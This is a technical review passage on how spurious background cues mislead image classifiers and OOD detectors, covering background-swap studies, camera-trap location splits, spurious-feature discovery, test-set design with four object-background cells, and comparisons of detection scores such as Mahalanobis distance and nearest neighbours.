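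Across ten networks, Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. The background-only results are harder to interpret because the covered rectangle shows the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Object size alone could therefore explain the 17.8% in the table, but not the 43.6%.

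An average gap also understates how much a particular background can mislead a classifier. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the classifier output the background's class. Searching many backgrounds will find more failures than drawing one at random, but a single background could also mislead the classifier on many objects. One scene from an insect photograph made a ResNet-50 label 52% of the other objects as insects.

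### Background swaps on newer classifiers

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, graded how poorly an object matches its background instead of comparing only matching and random backgrounds. They measured the distance between two classes by how much their final-layer weight vectors $w_c$ differ in direction, using ten classifiers. For each background, they ranked all ImageNet classes by their distance from the class originally photographed there, then pasted in objects from across the ranking. All 35 classifiers they tested were less accurate on objects from the farthest 25 ranks than on objects from the nearest 25, by 9 to 19 points. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after they adjusted for placement, size and the difficulty of individual backgrounds and cut-outs.

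The drop in accuracy depends on how one defines the distance between classes. It reappeared with distances from other image networks, but distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes with buildings or furniture, accuracy rose as the object became less fitting. The results therefore don't support a general rule that more unusual combinations of object and background are harder to classify.

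Bersch and colleagues also tested backgrounds without objects. Six representative networks still named the missing object's exact class, out of 1,000 possible classes, in 13.3% of cases. The researchers removed the objects by having a generative network fill the holes, and people inspected every result. Xiao and colleagues avoided this technique because such a network may have learned that a gap in a flower is best filled with an insect. Inspectors should notice a painted insect, but they may miss subtler cues to the object's class.

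The study is from 2026, but none of its 35 networks is newer than 2023. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 2025 model that answers questions about images. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was 86.5% overall and 70.6% in the worst group, even though they prompted it to ignore the background. These figures don't isolate the background's effect, because the model wasn't trained on this task and may misclassify some species on any background. Isolating the effect would require comparing the model's accuracy on the same class over water and over land.

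In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers to see which combinations cause the errors. He scored each kind of object by summing the softmax probabilities of its ImageNet classes. Compared with a plain grey background, a building behind an airplane lowered average accuracy by 51.3 points, and clouds lowered it by 4.2. No background lowered the accuracy on dogs by more than 2.1 points, so a single average over all objects would not describe either airplanes or dogs well.

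Combinations picked as the worst of many noisy results look worse than they really are. Li therefore used half of the classifiers to choose the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, then tested the other half on that assignment with new photographs. Their accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments of the same backgrounds. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference.

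Li's check for pasting errors is worth copying. He pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Only 14 of the 20 classifiers in the measuring half passed on the new photographs. However, the check compares only totals, so a classifier can still pass if pasting causes as many new errors as it removes.

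### Testing at new locations

Cut-outs aren't always available, and any pasted image may contain artefacts. If each image has a recorded camera location, a practitioner can instead train the classifier on images from some locations and test it on images from others.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, did this with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion when an animal passes. The background at each location hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. They selected 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images in 15 animal classes. They trained on ten locations, tested on nine others and used the last one for validation. They also tested at the ten training locations, using images from even days for training and odd days for testing so that both sets covered the same seasons.

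The table shows the percentage of images without the correct top prediction, leaving out empty frames.

| Input | Known locations | New locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06 | 41.04 | 21.98 |
| Animal cropped out by its bounding box | 8.14 | 19.56 | 11.42 |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the rise in error at new sites, measured in percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings matter. In relative terms, however, the error rises more for crops (140%) than for whole images (115%). Cropping also enlarges the animal in the network's input, so the comparison doesn't measure the background's share exactly. Lighting, camera type, viewing angle and the local mix of species also vary between sites, and cropping corrects for none of them. The test shows how well a classifier will work at a new site, but it can't show that the background caused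 the failures.

More training images from the same locations didn't help much. Accuracy on crops from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images per location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

For an OOD detector, this design covers only one of the two mistakes that a background can cause, which is rejecting a known species, such as a bobcat, at a new site. Beery and colleagues left testing on species unseen in training for later work. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) added such species, but together with a new region, so an unfamiliar animal also comes with an unfamiliar background. A spurious OOD test needs a new species in front of a known camera. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the original images, pairing them with photographs from the Serengeti to test transfer between continents.

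### Finding cues nobody has listed

Background swaps and location splits require someone to already suspect the background. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the cue may be an object that tends to appear with only one class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all of ImageNet for cues that lead the classifier to predict a class even when no object of that class is present.

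Their method starts by splitting a class's logit into parts. For class $k$, they multiply each feature by its weight in the final layer,

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x),$$

so that the entries of this vector add up to the logit, apart from the constant offset. They then apply principal component analysis to these vectors for the training images of class $k$. This yields perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered by how much the images vary along them. With $\bar\psi_k$ as the class average and $\mathbf{1}$ as a vector of ones, direction $l$ contributes

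$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1}^\top v_l)\; v_l^\top\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

to the logit, and all contributions plus a constant give the logit exactly. A direction with a large contribution often corresponds to a subset of the class, such as hummingbirds at a feeder.

For each of the 128 directions with the most variance, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a grey image and change its pixels, within a fixed limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. They use a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because this produces recognisable shapes where an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. They keep the ten directions whose generated images get the highest probability for the class.

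A person then looks at each generated image, the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l$, and heat maps of the regions responsible. They mark the direction as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, all five training images contain that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlight areas outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. There were 322 spurious features in 233 classes left after a second person checked the results.

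To confirm the findings on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked nine million images from another collection by $\alpha_l$ and looked for ones that contained the cue but not the class object. Four classifiers labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. The feeder is fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images, so a cue doesn't have to appear in most of a class's images to be sufficient for the prediction. Some of the feeder photographs showed bees, which are an ImageNet class, but the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird".

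Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet from such photographs, with 75 images for each of 100 features. (It also serves as an OOD benchmark, for instance in tests by Zohrabi and colleagues.) For each class, they measure how well a classifier's probability for that class separates real test images of the class from images with only the cue. The classifier's score is the AUROC averaged over the 100 classes. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network trained only on the 1,000 classes, reached 84.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 80.3%. ViT-B, a transformer with the same training classes, was less accurate at 81.1% but had a higher AUROC of 85.0%. Versions of the two models that were first trained on about 21,000 classes, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, reached AUROCs of 91.0% and 91.7%, respectively.

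These scores compare classifiers but don't estimate how often a deployed one will fail. Neuhaus and colleagues included an image only if at least two of four chosen classifiers got it wrong, which makes the set harder than a random sample of images of feeders and graffiti. The list of 322 features is also incomplete, because the search covers only ten directions per class in one network. It can miss cues that are spread over many directions or that other networks rely on.

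Once a cue is labelled, a newer method can show where in the image it affects the classifier and whether that effect differs between images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare heat maps from three networks: the one under audit, one trained to predict the cue, and a reference trained on data in which cue and class are roughly balanced. They divide each heat map into a grid and rank the cells. They then correlate the audited network's ranking with the cue network's, after removing from both what the reference network's ranking explains. For each image, they map the cells that contribute to the correlation, then cluster the maps to group images with similar patterns.

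Using Waterbirds, CelebA and three medical datasets, Achara and colleagues found that one dataset can contain several such patterns, each with a different error rate. A single average map would have blended them. The method needs labels for the cue, so it can't find one that nobody has thought to label, such as a bird feeder. Agreement between heat maps is also weaker evidence than a changed prediction, because two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons.

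### Predicting the background within one class

The measurements so far use the classifier's predictions. For a distance score, it also matters whether the features encode the background. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict the background from $\phi(x)$.

Zhang and Ranganath's decision trees were a probe of this kind, but they covered birds of both classes, so the class helped to predict the background. To avoid this, one can use only waterbirds, fit a linear model such as logistic regression to predict from their features whether each background is water or land, and test it on held-out waterbirds. If the features contain no background information within the class, the AUROC will be about 50%.

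The linear model must be tested on held-out images, because with 512 features and an offset it can normally separate any labelling of up to 513 points, including a random one. It would perfectly fit the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set and 56 on water, whatever the features contained. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled background labels is a useful check, and should give an AUROC near 50%.

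In natural photographs, the object may also help predict the background, for example if birds over water mostly have their wings spread. One can test for this by cutting out the same birds, putting them all on grey, and training a second probe to predict the original background. The second probe's accuracy measures how well the background can be predicted without any background pixels.

The AUROC also indicates how far apart the backgrounds are. If features on water and on land form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, with means separated by a Mahalanobis distance of $d$, the best linear probe has

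$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 give 76%, 92% and 98%. A probe fitted to few images will fall short of the best one, so the real separation may be larger than its AUROC implies.

A probe can succeed even if the classifier doesn't use the background. To measure that use, one can compute $(w_1 - w_2)^\top \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the average features on water and on land within the class. This gives the average change in the logit difference. If it is near zero and the probe's AUROC is high, the network encodes the background, but its predictions hardly depend on it on average. A successful probe also doesn't establish whether a familiar background brings an unfamiliar object closer to a known class, since $\delta$ may point in any direction.

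### A paired test in feature space

Placing the same unfamiliar object on two backgrounds directly measures the background's effect on a distance detector. The closest precedent is *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images of the same object at the same position and scale, but its objects belong to known classes. The version below, which uses unfamiliar objects and feature distances, was derived for this report and is not a published protocol.

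1. Cut out objects that belong to no training class.
2. Paste each one onto a neutral background and onto a familiar one, at the same position and size and with the same treatment of the edges. Take the familiar scenes from held-out photographs, because the network may have memorised those it trained on.
3. Compute the distance $D$ from each image's features to the nearest class mean, using the detector's own formula.
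4. Record the change $\Delta = D_{\text{familiar}} - D_{\text{neutral}}$ for each object, and whether the image crosses the detector's threshold.

Suppose a detector for waterbirds and landbirds accepts distances up to 5.0, and five objects give these invented results.

| Object | Distance on neutral background | Distance on a lake | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 6.1 | 4.4 | −1.7 |
| Buoy | 5.6 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
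| Canoe | 5.9 | 4.8 | −1.1 |
| Surfboard | 6.8 | 5.9 | −0.9 |
| Bicycle | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 |

The detector rejects all five objects on the neutral background and accepts three of them on the lake. The average change is −0.90 with a standard error of 0.29, for a 95% confidence interval of about −1.7 to −0.1. Because the objects differ so much from one another, the standard error would be 0.57 without the pairing, and the same data would be compatible with no effect. A real test needs several scenes of each kind and far more than five objects.

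The direction of the change matters as much as its size. Let $a = \phi_{\text{neutral}} - \mu_c$ be the displacement from the nearest class mean, and let $\delta$ now be the change in features caused by the new background. If the nearest class stays the same, the squared Mahalanobis distance changes by

$$2\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} a + \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta .$$

The second term is never negative, so the image gets closer only if the first term is negative and larger in magnitude. In the earlier two-feature example, the lake moved the boat from (0, 0) to (0, 3), with the waterbird mean at (1, 3). The terms are −18 and 9, so the squared distance falls from 10 to 1. A background that moved the boat equally far in the opposite direction would have raised it to 37.

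Similarly, *DECAF* (You, 2026) shows that classifier outputs can react almost equally strongly to a background change even when the classifiers behave differently in other tests. In such cases, drawn from an audit of 72 models on ImageNet-9, the strength of the reaction identified the behaviour 35.0% of the time, close to the one in three expected from guessing. The figure was 96.4% when the audit gradually revealed both versions of the image and separated reactions that agreed with the final effect from those that opposed it or disappeared.

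The choice of neutral background can also produce a false result. Plain grey is unlike any training photograph, so an image may be closer to the bird means on a lake than on grey merely because a lake is a real scene. A second neutral background associated with neither class, such as a street or a kitchen, can test this. If the distance falls as much in the kitchen as on the lake, the familiar background isn't the cause. The boat can also be pasted into a forest. If the background is responsible, the nearest class mean should change from waterbird to landbird.

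## Building a test set that separates new objects from new backgrounds

A test set for an OOD detector needs a correct answer, accept or reject, for every image. The answer is obvious for a gull on a lake or a cat in a kitchen. But whether to accept a gull in a kitchen depends on what the detector is for, so the builder has to decide that before collecting any images.

### Should a known object in a new place raise an alarm?

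Zhang and Ranganath's factory owners want to detect defects, not good products in new surroundings. In *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about a self-driving car. On a trip across a continent, the car should keep driving past unfamiliar styles of house but hand control to the driver at a type of intersection or bridge it has never encountered. The researchers call changes that matter to the task "content" and all other changes "style". They define style using training images from several labelled environments, such as different landscapes that contain the same classes of object. This makes explicit which changes count as style, but only for the kinds of variation that the training environments include.

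The case for flagging new settings starts from the harm that classifier errors do to users. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) contrast detecting new classes with detecting failures, a broader aim that also covers changes that don't alter the correct label. In Beery and colleagues' camera-trap study, the classifier mislabelled 41% of the whole images from new locations. A biologist would want to know about those errors, and so might prefer the broader aim.

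Rejecting every image from a new location would alert her to the change, but out of 100 animals, it would discard 59 correct labels to prevent 41 wrong ones. A single warning that the camera has moved would probably be more useful to her.

Failure detection is also an awkward basis for a test set, because the correct answer for the gull in the kitchen then depends on whether a particular classifier recognises it, which can change after retraining. Answers based on the object alone stay fixed, so they are the better default for comparing detectors. If the builder also records whether each background is new, someone who wants a detector to flag new backgrounds can reuse the same images with different answers.

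### Four cells instead of one average

A test needs images of known and new objects on both familiar and new backgrounds, with a separate result for each of the four combinations.

As an invented example, suppose a detector depends more on the background than on the object. A known object adds 1 to its score, and a familiar background adds 2. Scores in each cell are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.36 accepts 95% of known objects on familiar backgrounds.

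| Object | Background | Average score | Accepted | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Familiar | 3 | 95% | accept |
| Known | New | 1 | 36% | accept |
| New | Familiar | 2 | 74% | reject |
| New | New | 0 | 9% | reject |

The detector fails in both middle rows, rejecting most gulls in kitchens and accepting most boats on lakes. The AUROC for each pairing of a known-object cell with a new-object cell shows the same pattern without requiring a threshold.

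| | New object, familiar background | New object, new background |
|---|---|---|
| **Known object, familiar background** | 76% | 98% |
| **Known object, new background** | 24% | 76% |

If a researcher pools all the images, the resulting AUROC is a weighted average of these four values,

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, A_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of known-object images in cell $i$, $q_j$ the share of new-object images in cell $j$, and $A_{ij}$ the AUROC for that pair of cells. Let 95% of the known objects be on familiar backgrounds and 90% of the new objects on new ones, as can easily happen when a builder adds a few spurious OOD images to a standard test. The pooled AUROC is then 94.8%. The same detector ranks a boat on a lake above a gull in a kitchen three times out of four.

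Giving the four pairings equal weight lowers the average to 69%, which looks poor but still doesn't show which pairings the detector fails on. If the builder had decided that the detector should flag new settings, the gull in the kitchen would be an image to reject. The detector separates it from a gull on a lake with an AUROC of 92%, so one of its two failures would count as a success.

In a dataset like Waterbirds, the test images of known objects on familiar backgrounds need a further split into majority and minority groups. The FPR95 values of two detectors are comparable only if both were tested on known images with the same mix of these groups.

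Smeu and colleagues' COCOShift comes close to this design. They pasted objects from COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, onto nine kinds of landscape from Places. Five kinds appear in training and four only in testing. They also divided the object classes into known and new, and varied the correlation between objects and landscapes in the training set from 50% (balanced) to 95%. Most of their reported results come from the four unseen landscapes, which corresponds to the 76% in the bottom right of the table above. Those results show whether a detector can ignore a new background. Testing whether a familiar background hides a new object requires new objects on the five training landscapes.

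Natural photographs can also supply test images of known objects in new places. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) separately varies six properties of images of known objects: shape, pose, texture, surroundings, weather, and whether something covers part of the object. Separating these properties matters because a known object in a new setting often also appears in new weather or at a new angle, and a detector may react to those changes instead of the setting.

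### What the existing OOD images contain

Zohrabi and colleagues assembled five tests of spurious OOD detection. Only one consistently shows a new object in front of a familiar background.

| Training classes | OOD images | New object? | Familiar cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird, landbird | Land and water scenes | No object | Background |
| CelebA: two hair colours | Bald men | A face without hair | Gender |
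| UrbanCars: urban car, country car | Scenes without a car | None, or only the second cue | Background and a second object |
| Animals MetaCoCo: 24 animals | Two other animals | Yes | Eight kinds of setting |
| Spurious ImageNet: 100 ImageNet classes | Feeders, graffiti and other cues without the class object | Often the cue itself | One cue per class |

The CelebA tests use photographs of bald men as out-of-distribution images. Ming and colleagues train on grey against non-grey hair, and Zohrabi and colleagues on blond against non-blond. A bald man has neither grey nor blond hair, so "non-grey" and "non-blond" are arguably correct labels for him, and a detector that accepts him has made no clear mistake. The tests also cover only one value of the gender cue, since they include no bald women. Results from the two versions are not interchangeable, because most men in the blond-hair training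 set are non-blond, whereas in the grey-hair set being male is correlated with grey hair. The same photographs can therefore draw the classifier towards the catch-all class in one task and away from it in the other.

UrbanCars tests two cues at once. Each training image is a composite of an urban or country car, a scene from Places and a second object to the right of the car. Both the scene and the object usually match the car's class. In the version Zohrabi and colleagues generated, each cue matches in 95% of images. Of the 3,996 country cars, 3,606 have a country scene and a country object, 380 have one urban cue, and 10 have two. The OOD images leave out the car and show either the scene alone or the scene with the second object. Comparing the two kinds would show how much the object adds to the effect of the scene. Neither kind contains an unfamiliar vehicle, so the test doesn't measure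 how a detector would respond to a tractor on a country road.

In Spurious ImageNet, a feeder makes a classifier predict "hummingbird." The feeder is both the cue and an object outside the training classes, so this case doesn't cleanly separate object from background. Zohrabi and colleagues describe a second kind of case, where two classes share the cue. A jet of water can appear with a fireboat or a fountain, but the classifier associates it mainly with the fireboat. If fountains are among the training classes, a photograph of a fountain labeled "fireboat" is a misclassified in-distribution (ID) image.

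Animals MetaCoCo comes closest to the definition of spurious OOD. Zohrabi and colleagues selected and cleaned 31,625 photographs of 26 animals, each labelled with one of eight settings: at home, autumn, dim, grass, in a cage, on snow, rock or water. They hold out two animals at a time and train on the other 24. The images are real photographs, so they have no pasted edges. Zohrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations between animal and setting are weaker than in the composites. The correlations also vary by animal. Of 553 dolphins, 425 are in water, while the cats are spread over all eight settings. "Dim" describes the light more than the place, and a cage can hide part of the animal.

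These labels would also allow a full two-by-two test, which Zohrabi and colleagues didn't set up. The test could use wolves and foxes as the new objects and snow as the new background, with all three removed from the training data. The published counts then give the following numbers of images.

| | Not on snow | On snow |
|---|---|---|
| **24 known animals** | 27,422, to divide between training and testing | 1,968 |
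| **Wolves and foxes** | 1,924 | 311 |

Seven of the known animals, including dolphins and giraffes, have no snow photographs, so the two cells in the top row contain different mixes of animals. Restricting the test to the 17 animals that have both kinds of photograph solves this. Each photograph has only one setting label, so pictures labelled "dim" or "rock" may also show snow and would need checking. ImageNet contains wolves, foxes and snow, so for a network pretrained on it, these are new only relative to the 24-class task.

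The score for a pair of held-out animals depends on how distinctive the animals are as well as on their settings. A wolf resembles the dogs in the training set, for example, while a dolphin resembles little else. Comparing animals within one setting, such as wolves on grass with known animals on grass, keeps the background fixed but doesn't remove the effect of resemblance. This is a reason to rotate through many pairs of held-out animals.

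### Empty scenes and house numbers

Ming and colleagues give a boat as their example, but their Waterbirds test uses scenes with no object. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) follows them and uses the empty set in place of the object's features in its notation.

A detector can score an empty lake and a boat on that lake quite differently. The boat covers some of the water and adds its own features, which may make the image less similar to the waterbird images. It may also share features with a bird, such as a pale shape above the waterline, which would make the image more similar to them. A detector that responds only to whether there is a foreground object would do well on empty scenes and fail on every boat. We therefore can't infer from the published Waterbirds results whether boats would be easier or harder to detect than empty scenes.

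Pasting adds another difference, because every bird in Waterbirds is a cut-out on a new scene, while the empty scenes are untouched photographs. A detector could in principle separate the two by the edges of the cut-outs, without having learned anything about birds. To rule this out, a builder can paste boats onto the scenes using the same procedure and the same range of sizes and positions as for the birds. For the empty-scene condition, the builder can paste a patch of one lake onto another, which leaves similar edges.

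Empty scenes are still worth testing if the classifier will be given them in use. Motion-triggered cameras, for example, record many frames with no animal, and labeling one of them "bobcat" is an error. The results need a separate column for empty scenes so that they aren't counted with new objects.

The usual non-spurious sets differ too much from bird photographs, and not only in their backgrounds. LSUN and iSUN at least consist of scenes, which Ming and colleagues give as the reason their detector accepted more of them than of the SVHN house numbers. Zohrabi and colleagues use a resized version of LSUN, so a detector could also recognise its images by traces of the resizing. In all five of their tasks, the nearest-neighbour score, an ordinary baseline, reached an average AUROC of at least 99.8% over the three sets, using features from a ResNet-50 that they left unchanged. These sets therefore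 can't show whether another detector is better.

The choice among these sets can also determine how good a detector looks. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with extra outlier images accepted 2.7% of the SVHN images but 38.0% of the iSUN images. An average over several such sets therefore depends mostly on which ones the researcher included.

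Pasting the same new objects onto familiar and unfamiliar scenes fixes both problems. The pairs from the feature-space test can be reused here. If the boats on lakes and the boats in streets differ only in the scene, a gap between their AUROCs measures the effect of the background. Known birds also need to be pasted onto both kinds of scene, so that a street doesn't become a sign of a new object.

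### Known classes among the OOD images

OOD sets also contain labelling errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023) audited widely used OOD sets for ImageNet and found objects from the training classes, in some sets in more than half of the images (summarised in Balachandran, 2026, *Decodable but Not Detectable*). They then released NINCO, a replacement that they cleaned by hand.

The effect on a good detector is easy to work out. Let $c$ be the share of "OOD" images that really show a known object, and suppose the detector scores these like any other known image. If its true AUROC is $A$, the measured value is

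$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A + \frac{c}{2} .$$

FPR95 changes in the same way, from $F$ to $(1-c)F + 0.95c$. With half the set mislabelled, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 75% and an FPR95 of 47.5%.

A detector that depends on the background may lose much less. Suppose the mislabelled images show known objects on new backgrounds, like the gull in the kitchen. The detector in the four-cell example separates these from ordinary ID images with an AUROC of 92%, and new objects on new backgrounds with 98%. On the half-mislabelled set it gets about 95%, 20 points above the perfect detector. Contamination can therefore reverse a ranking in favour of the background-dependent detectors that the test is supposed to expose.

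Cleaning by hand removes the known objects but leaves any other differences between the two collections. Yang and colleagues designed ImageNet-OOD to address both problems. Its classes are new, but its images otherwise differ as little as possible from the ImageNet training images. The check is simpler for Waterbirds but still necessary, because a photograph of a natural lake may well include a duck.

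Another error is choosing a difficult OOD class that the network has already trained on. Balachandran found such a case while testing a detector on scanned documents. The supposed OOD class was "memo", but the classifier's training data and the detector's reference data for normal documents both included memos. The table gives the average AUROC (%) over five runs before and after he removed memos from both datasets and retrained the classifier.

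| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Balachandran's own, based on switching off parts of the network | 32.6 | 91.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5 | 93.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4 | 92.4 |

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour results are the better guide to the effect of such a leak. A detector that scored memos like any other trained class would have an AUROC near 50%, and both baselines are fairly close to that. An AUROC as low as 32.6% means that memos looked more typical than the other known documents, which may not be true of another leaked class. When Balachandran kept the same network and reference data but switched the OOD class to advertisements, which the network had never trained on, his detector reached 93.6%. Most of the poor result therefore comes from the leak rather than from a weakness in the detector.

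He also proposes a rule for spotting a leak without retraining. It flags a leak when a linear model given the labels separates a trained class from the others almost perfectly, but detectors given only the reference data do badly, with a best AUROC below 65%. On image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It also flagged one of 24 standard dataset pairs, which he attributes to a difficult class rather than a leak.

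The preprint has a single author, and its original case concerns documents. The 52 image cases come from four trained networks, so they aren't independent, and the 65% cut-off may not apply to other tasks. A spurious OOD image could also trigger the rule, since a new object that is easy to recognise with labels may be hard to detect by distance when it shares its background with a known class. The mechanism needs little further evidence, because a distance score should accept whatever is in its reference data. Anyone who holds out classes, as in Animals MetaCoCo, should remove them from both the classifier's training set and the images that supply the class means, the covariance matrix and the stored neighbours. Comparing the file lists checks this more quickly and reliably than any statistical rule.

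### Seeds and the number of runs

Results on a composite dataset vary between training runs and with the random seed that pairs objects with scenes, as Zhang and Ranganath found for Waterbirds. An evaluation therefore needs enough runs to account for both sources of variation.

Let the results vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ between generated datasets and $\sigma_t$ between training runs on the same dataset. With $G$ datasets and $T$ runs on each, the standard error of the mean is

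$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_g^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{G\,T}} .$$

For FPR95 on empty scenes at $r = 0.5$, Ming and colleagues report a standard deviation of 12.4 points over four runs. This example uses that figure for $\sigma_t$, the variation between training runs, and 8 points for $\sigma_g$, the variation between generated datasets. The 8 points is a guess, because measuring $\sigma_g$ would need an experiment designed for it. With these values, four runs on one dataset give a standard error of 10.1 points, while one run on each of four datasets gives 7.4 points for the same amount of training. Even a hundred runs on one dataset would leave a standard error of 8.1 points, so each run should use a newly generated dataset.

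Small differences between detectors take many runs to confirm. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent runs of each method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single run. At 12.4 points, that is 7 runs of each for a difference of 20 points in FPR95, 25 for 10 points and 97 for 5 points. Most papers use three to five.

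Comparing two scores on the same trained networks reduces the number of runs needed, because much of the variation affects both scores and cancels in the difference. If the two scores' results have a correlation of 0.8 across networks, the 25 runs needed for a 10-point difference fall to 5, although the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs. Two training methods can't be compared on the same networks because each produces its own, but they can at least share the generated datasets.

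The standard deviation differs greatly between methods, and even between settings of one method, so a small pilot is useful for estimating it. On Waterbirds, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports an FPR95 of 11.4 ± 0.4 for its training method at the best value of one setting, and 51.8 ± 31.4 at five times that value.

A tiny standard deviation can also mean that nothing relevant varied. Zohrabi and colleagues repeated each experiment with five seeds, and the AUROC of their nearest-neighbour score on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 0.0. The network was fixed and the score involves no training, so the seeds had little to change unless they also produced new composites, and the near-zero spread suggests that they didn't. The spread doesn't measure how the result would vary with a new pairing of birds and scenes. A builder can measure that, even with a fixed network,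 by regenerating the dataset and recomputing the scores.

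## Choosing the feature extractor and the score

Building a detector means choosing a network to compute the features, a layer to take them from, and a score. Published comparisons conflict on all three choices, partly because papers that seem to compare only scores also differ in their networks, layers and datasets.

Most builders start from a network pre-trained on a large image collection such as ImageNet. They can fine-tune it, updating its weights by training it further on their own task, or freeze it and use its features as they are. They can still classify new classes with a frozen network by training a new final layer on its features.

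### Five scores on fine-tuned networks

Ming and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and trained one from scratch for the coloured digits. They compared five scores on these three tasks: the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, ODIN and a score based on Gram matrices. ODIN is a variant of the maximum softmax probability that first changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability, then divides the logits by a temperature. The Gram score multiplies the activations of pairs of features in the same layer and checks whether the products fall within the range found in training. An image can therefore get a poor score for an unusual combination of features even if each feature is common.

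The table gives FPR95 in percent, for spurious and non-spurious OOD images.

| Score | Digits, spurious | Digits, non-spurious | Waterbirds, spurious | Waterbirds, non-spurious | CelebA, spurious | CelebA, non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 43.0 | 3.2 | 74.7 | 47.5 | 83.7 | 22.6 |
| ODIN | 38.1 | 1.9 | 77.3 | 34.1 | 81.1 | 11.5 |
| Energy | 30.5 | 7.7 | 74.2 | 37.4 | 71.3 | 13.9 |
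| Mahalanobis | 15.0 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 0.8 | 78.8 | 2.3 |
| Gram | 4.3 | 0.1 | 58.3 | 0.7 | 81.2 | 3.1 |

On Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, changing from softmax to the Mahalanobis distance lowered FPR95 by 47 points on non-spurious images, to 0.8%, but by only 5 points on empty land and water scenes, to 69.4%. A builder who had tested only on non-spurious images, such as house numbers, would have concluded that the Mahalanobis distance solves the problem.

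No score was best on all three of Ming and colleagues' tasks. They write that the Mahalanobis distance brought the clearest improvement on spurious images, but in their results the Gram score did better by 11 points on each of two tasks. On CelebA, the energy score was best and the Gram score was hardly better than softmax.

The comparison includes standard deviations only for the energy score. That score's FPR95 on the Waterbirds scenes had a standard deviation of 13 points over four runs, so the 5 points by which it trails the Mahalanobis distance could easily be chance. The evidence for distance scores is stronger on the digits, where the Mahalanobis distance beat softmax by 28 points.

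### Frozen features on five datasets

Zohrabi and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 11 existing scores on the five spurious OOD tests described earlier. In their main experiments, they used features from a frozen ResNet-50 and the strongest correlation available for each dataset ($r = 0.9$ for Waterbirds). The table shows AUROC in percent for six of the scores.

| Score | Waterbirds (2 classes) | CelebA (2) | UrbanCars (2) | Animals MetaCoCo (24) | Spurious ImageNet (100) |
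|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 |
| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 |
| GradNorm | 79.5 | 38.0 | 46.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 59.4 | 33.6 | 47.4 | 81.9 | 68.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 |

GradNorm compares the predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution and uses the size of the resulting gradient as its score. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a variant that also accounts for how far an image lies from the training set as a whole.

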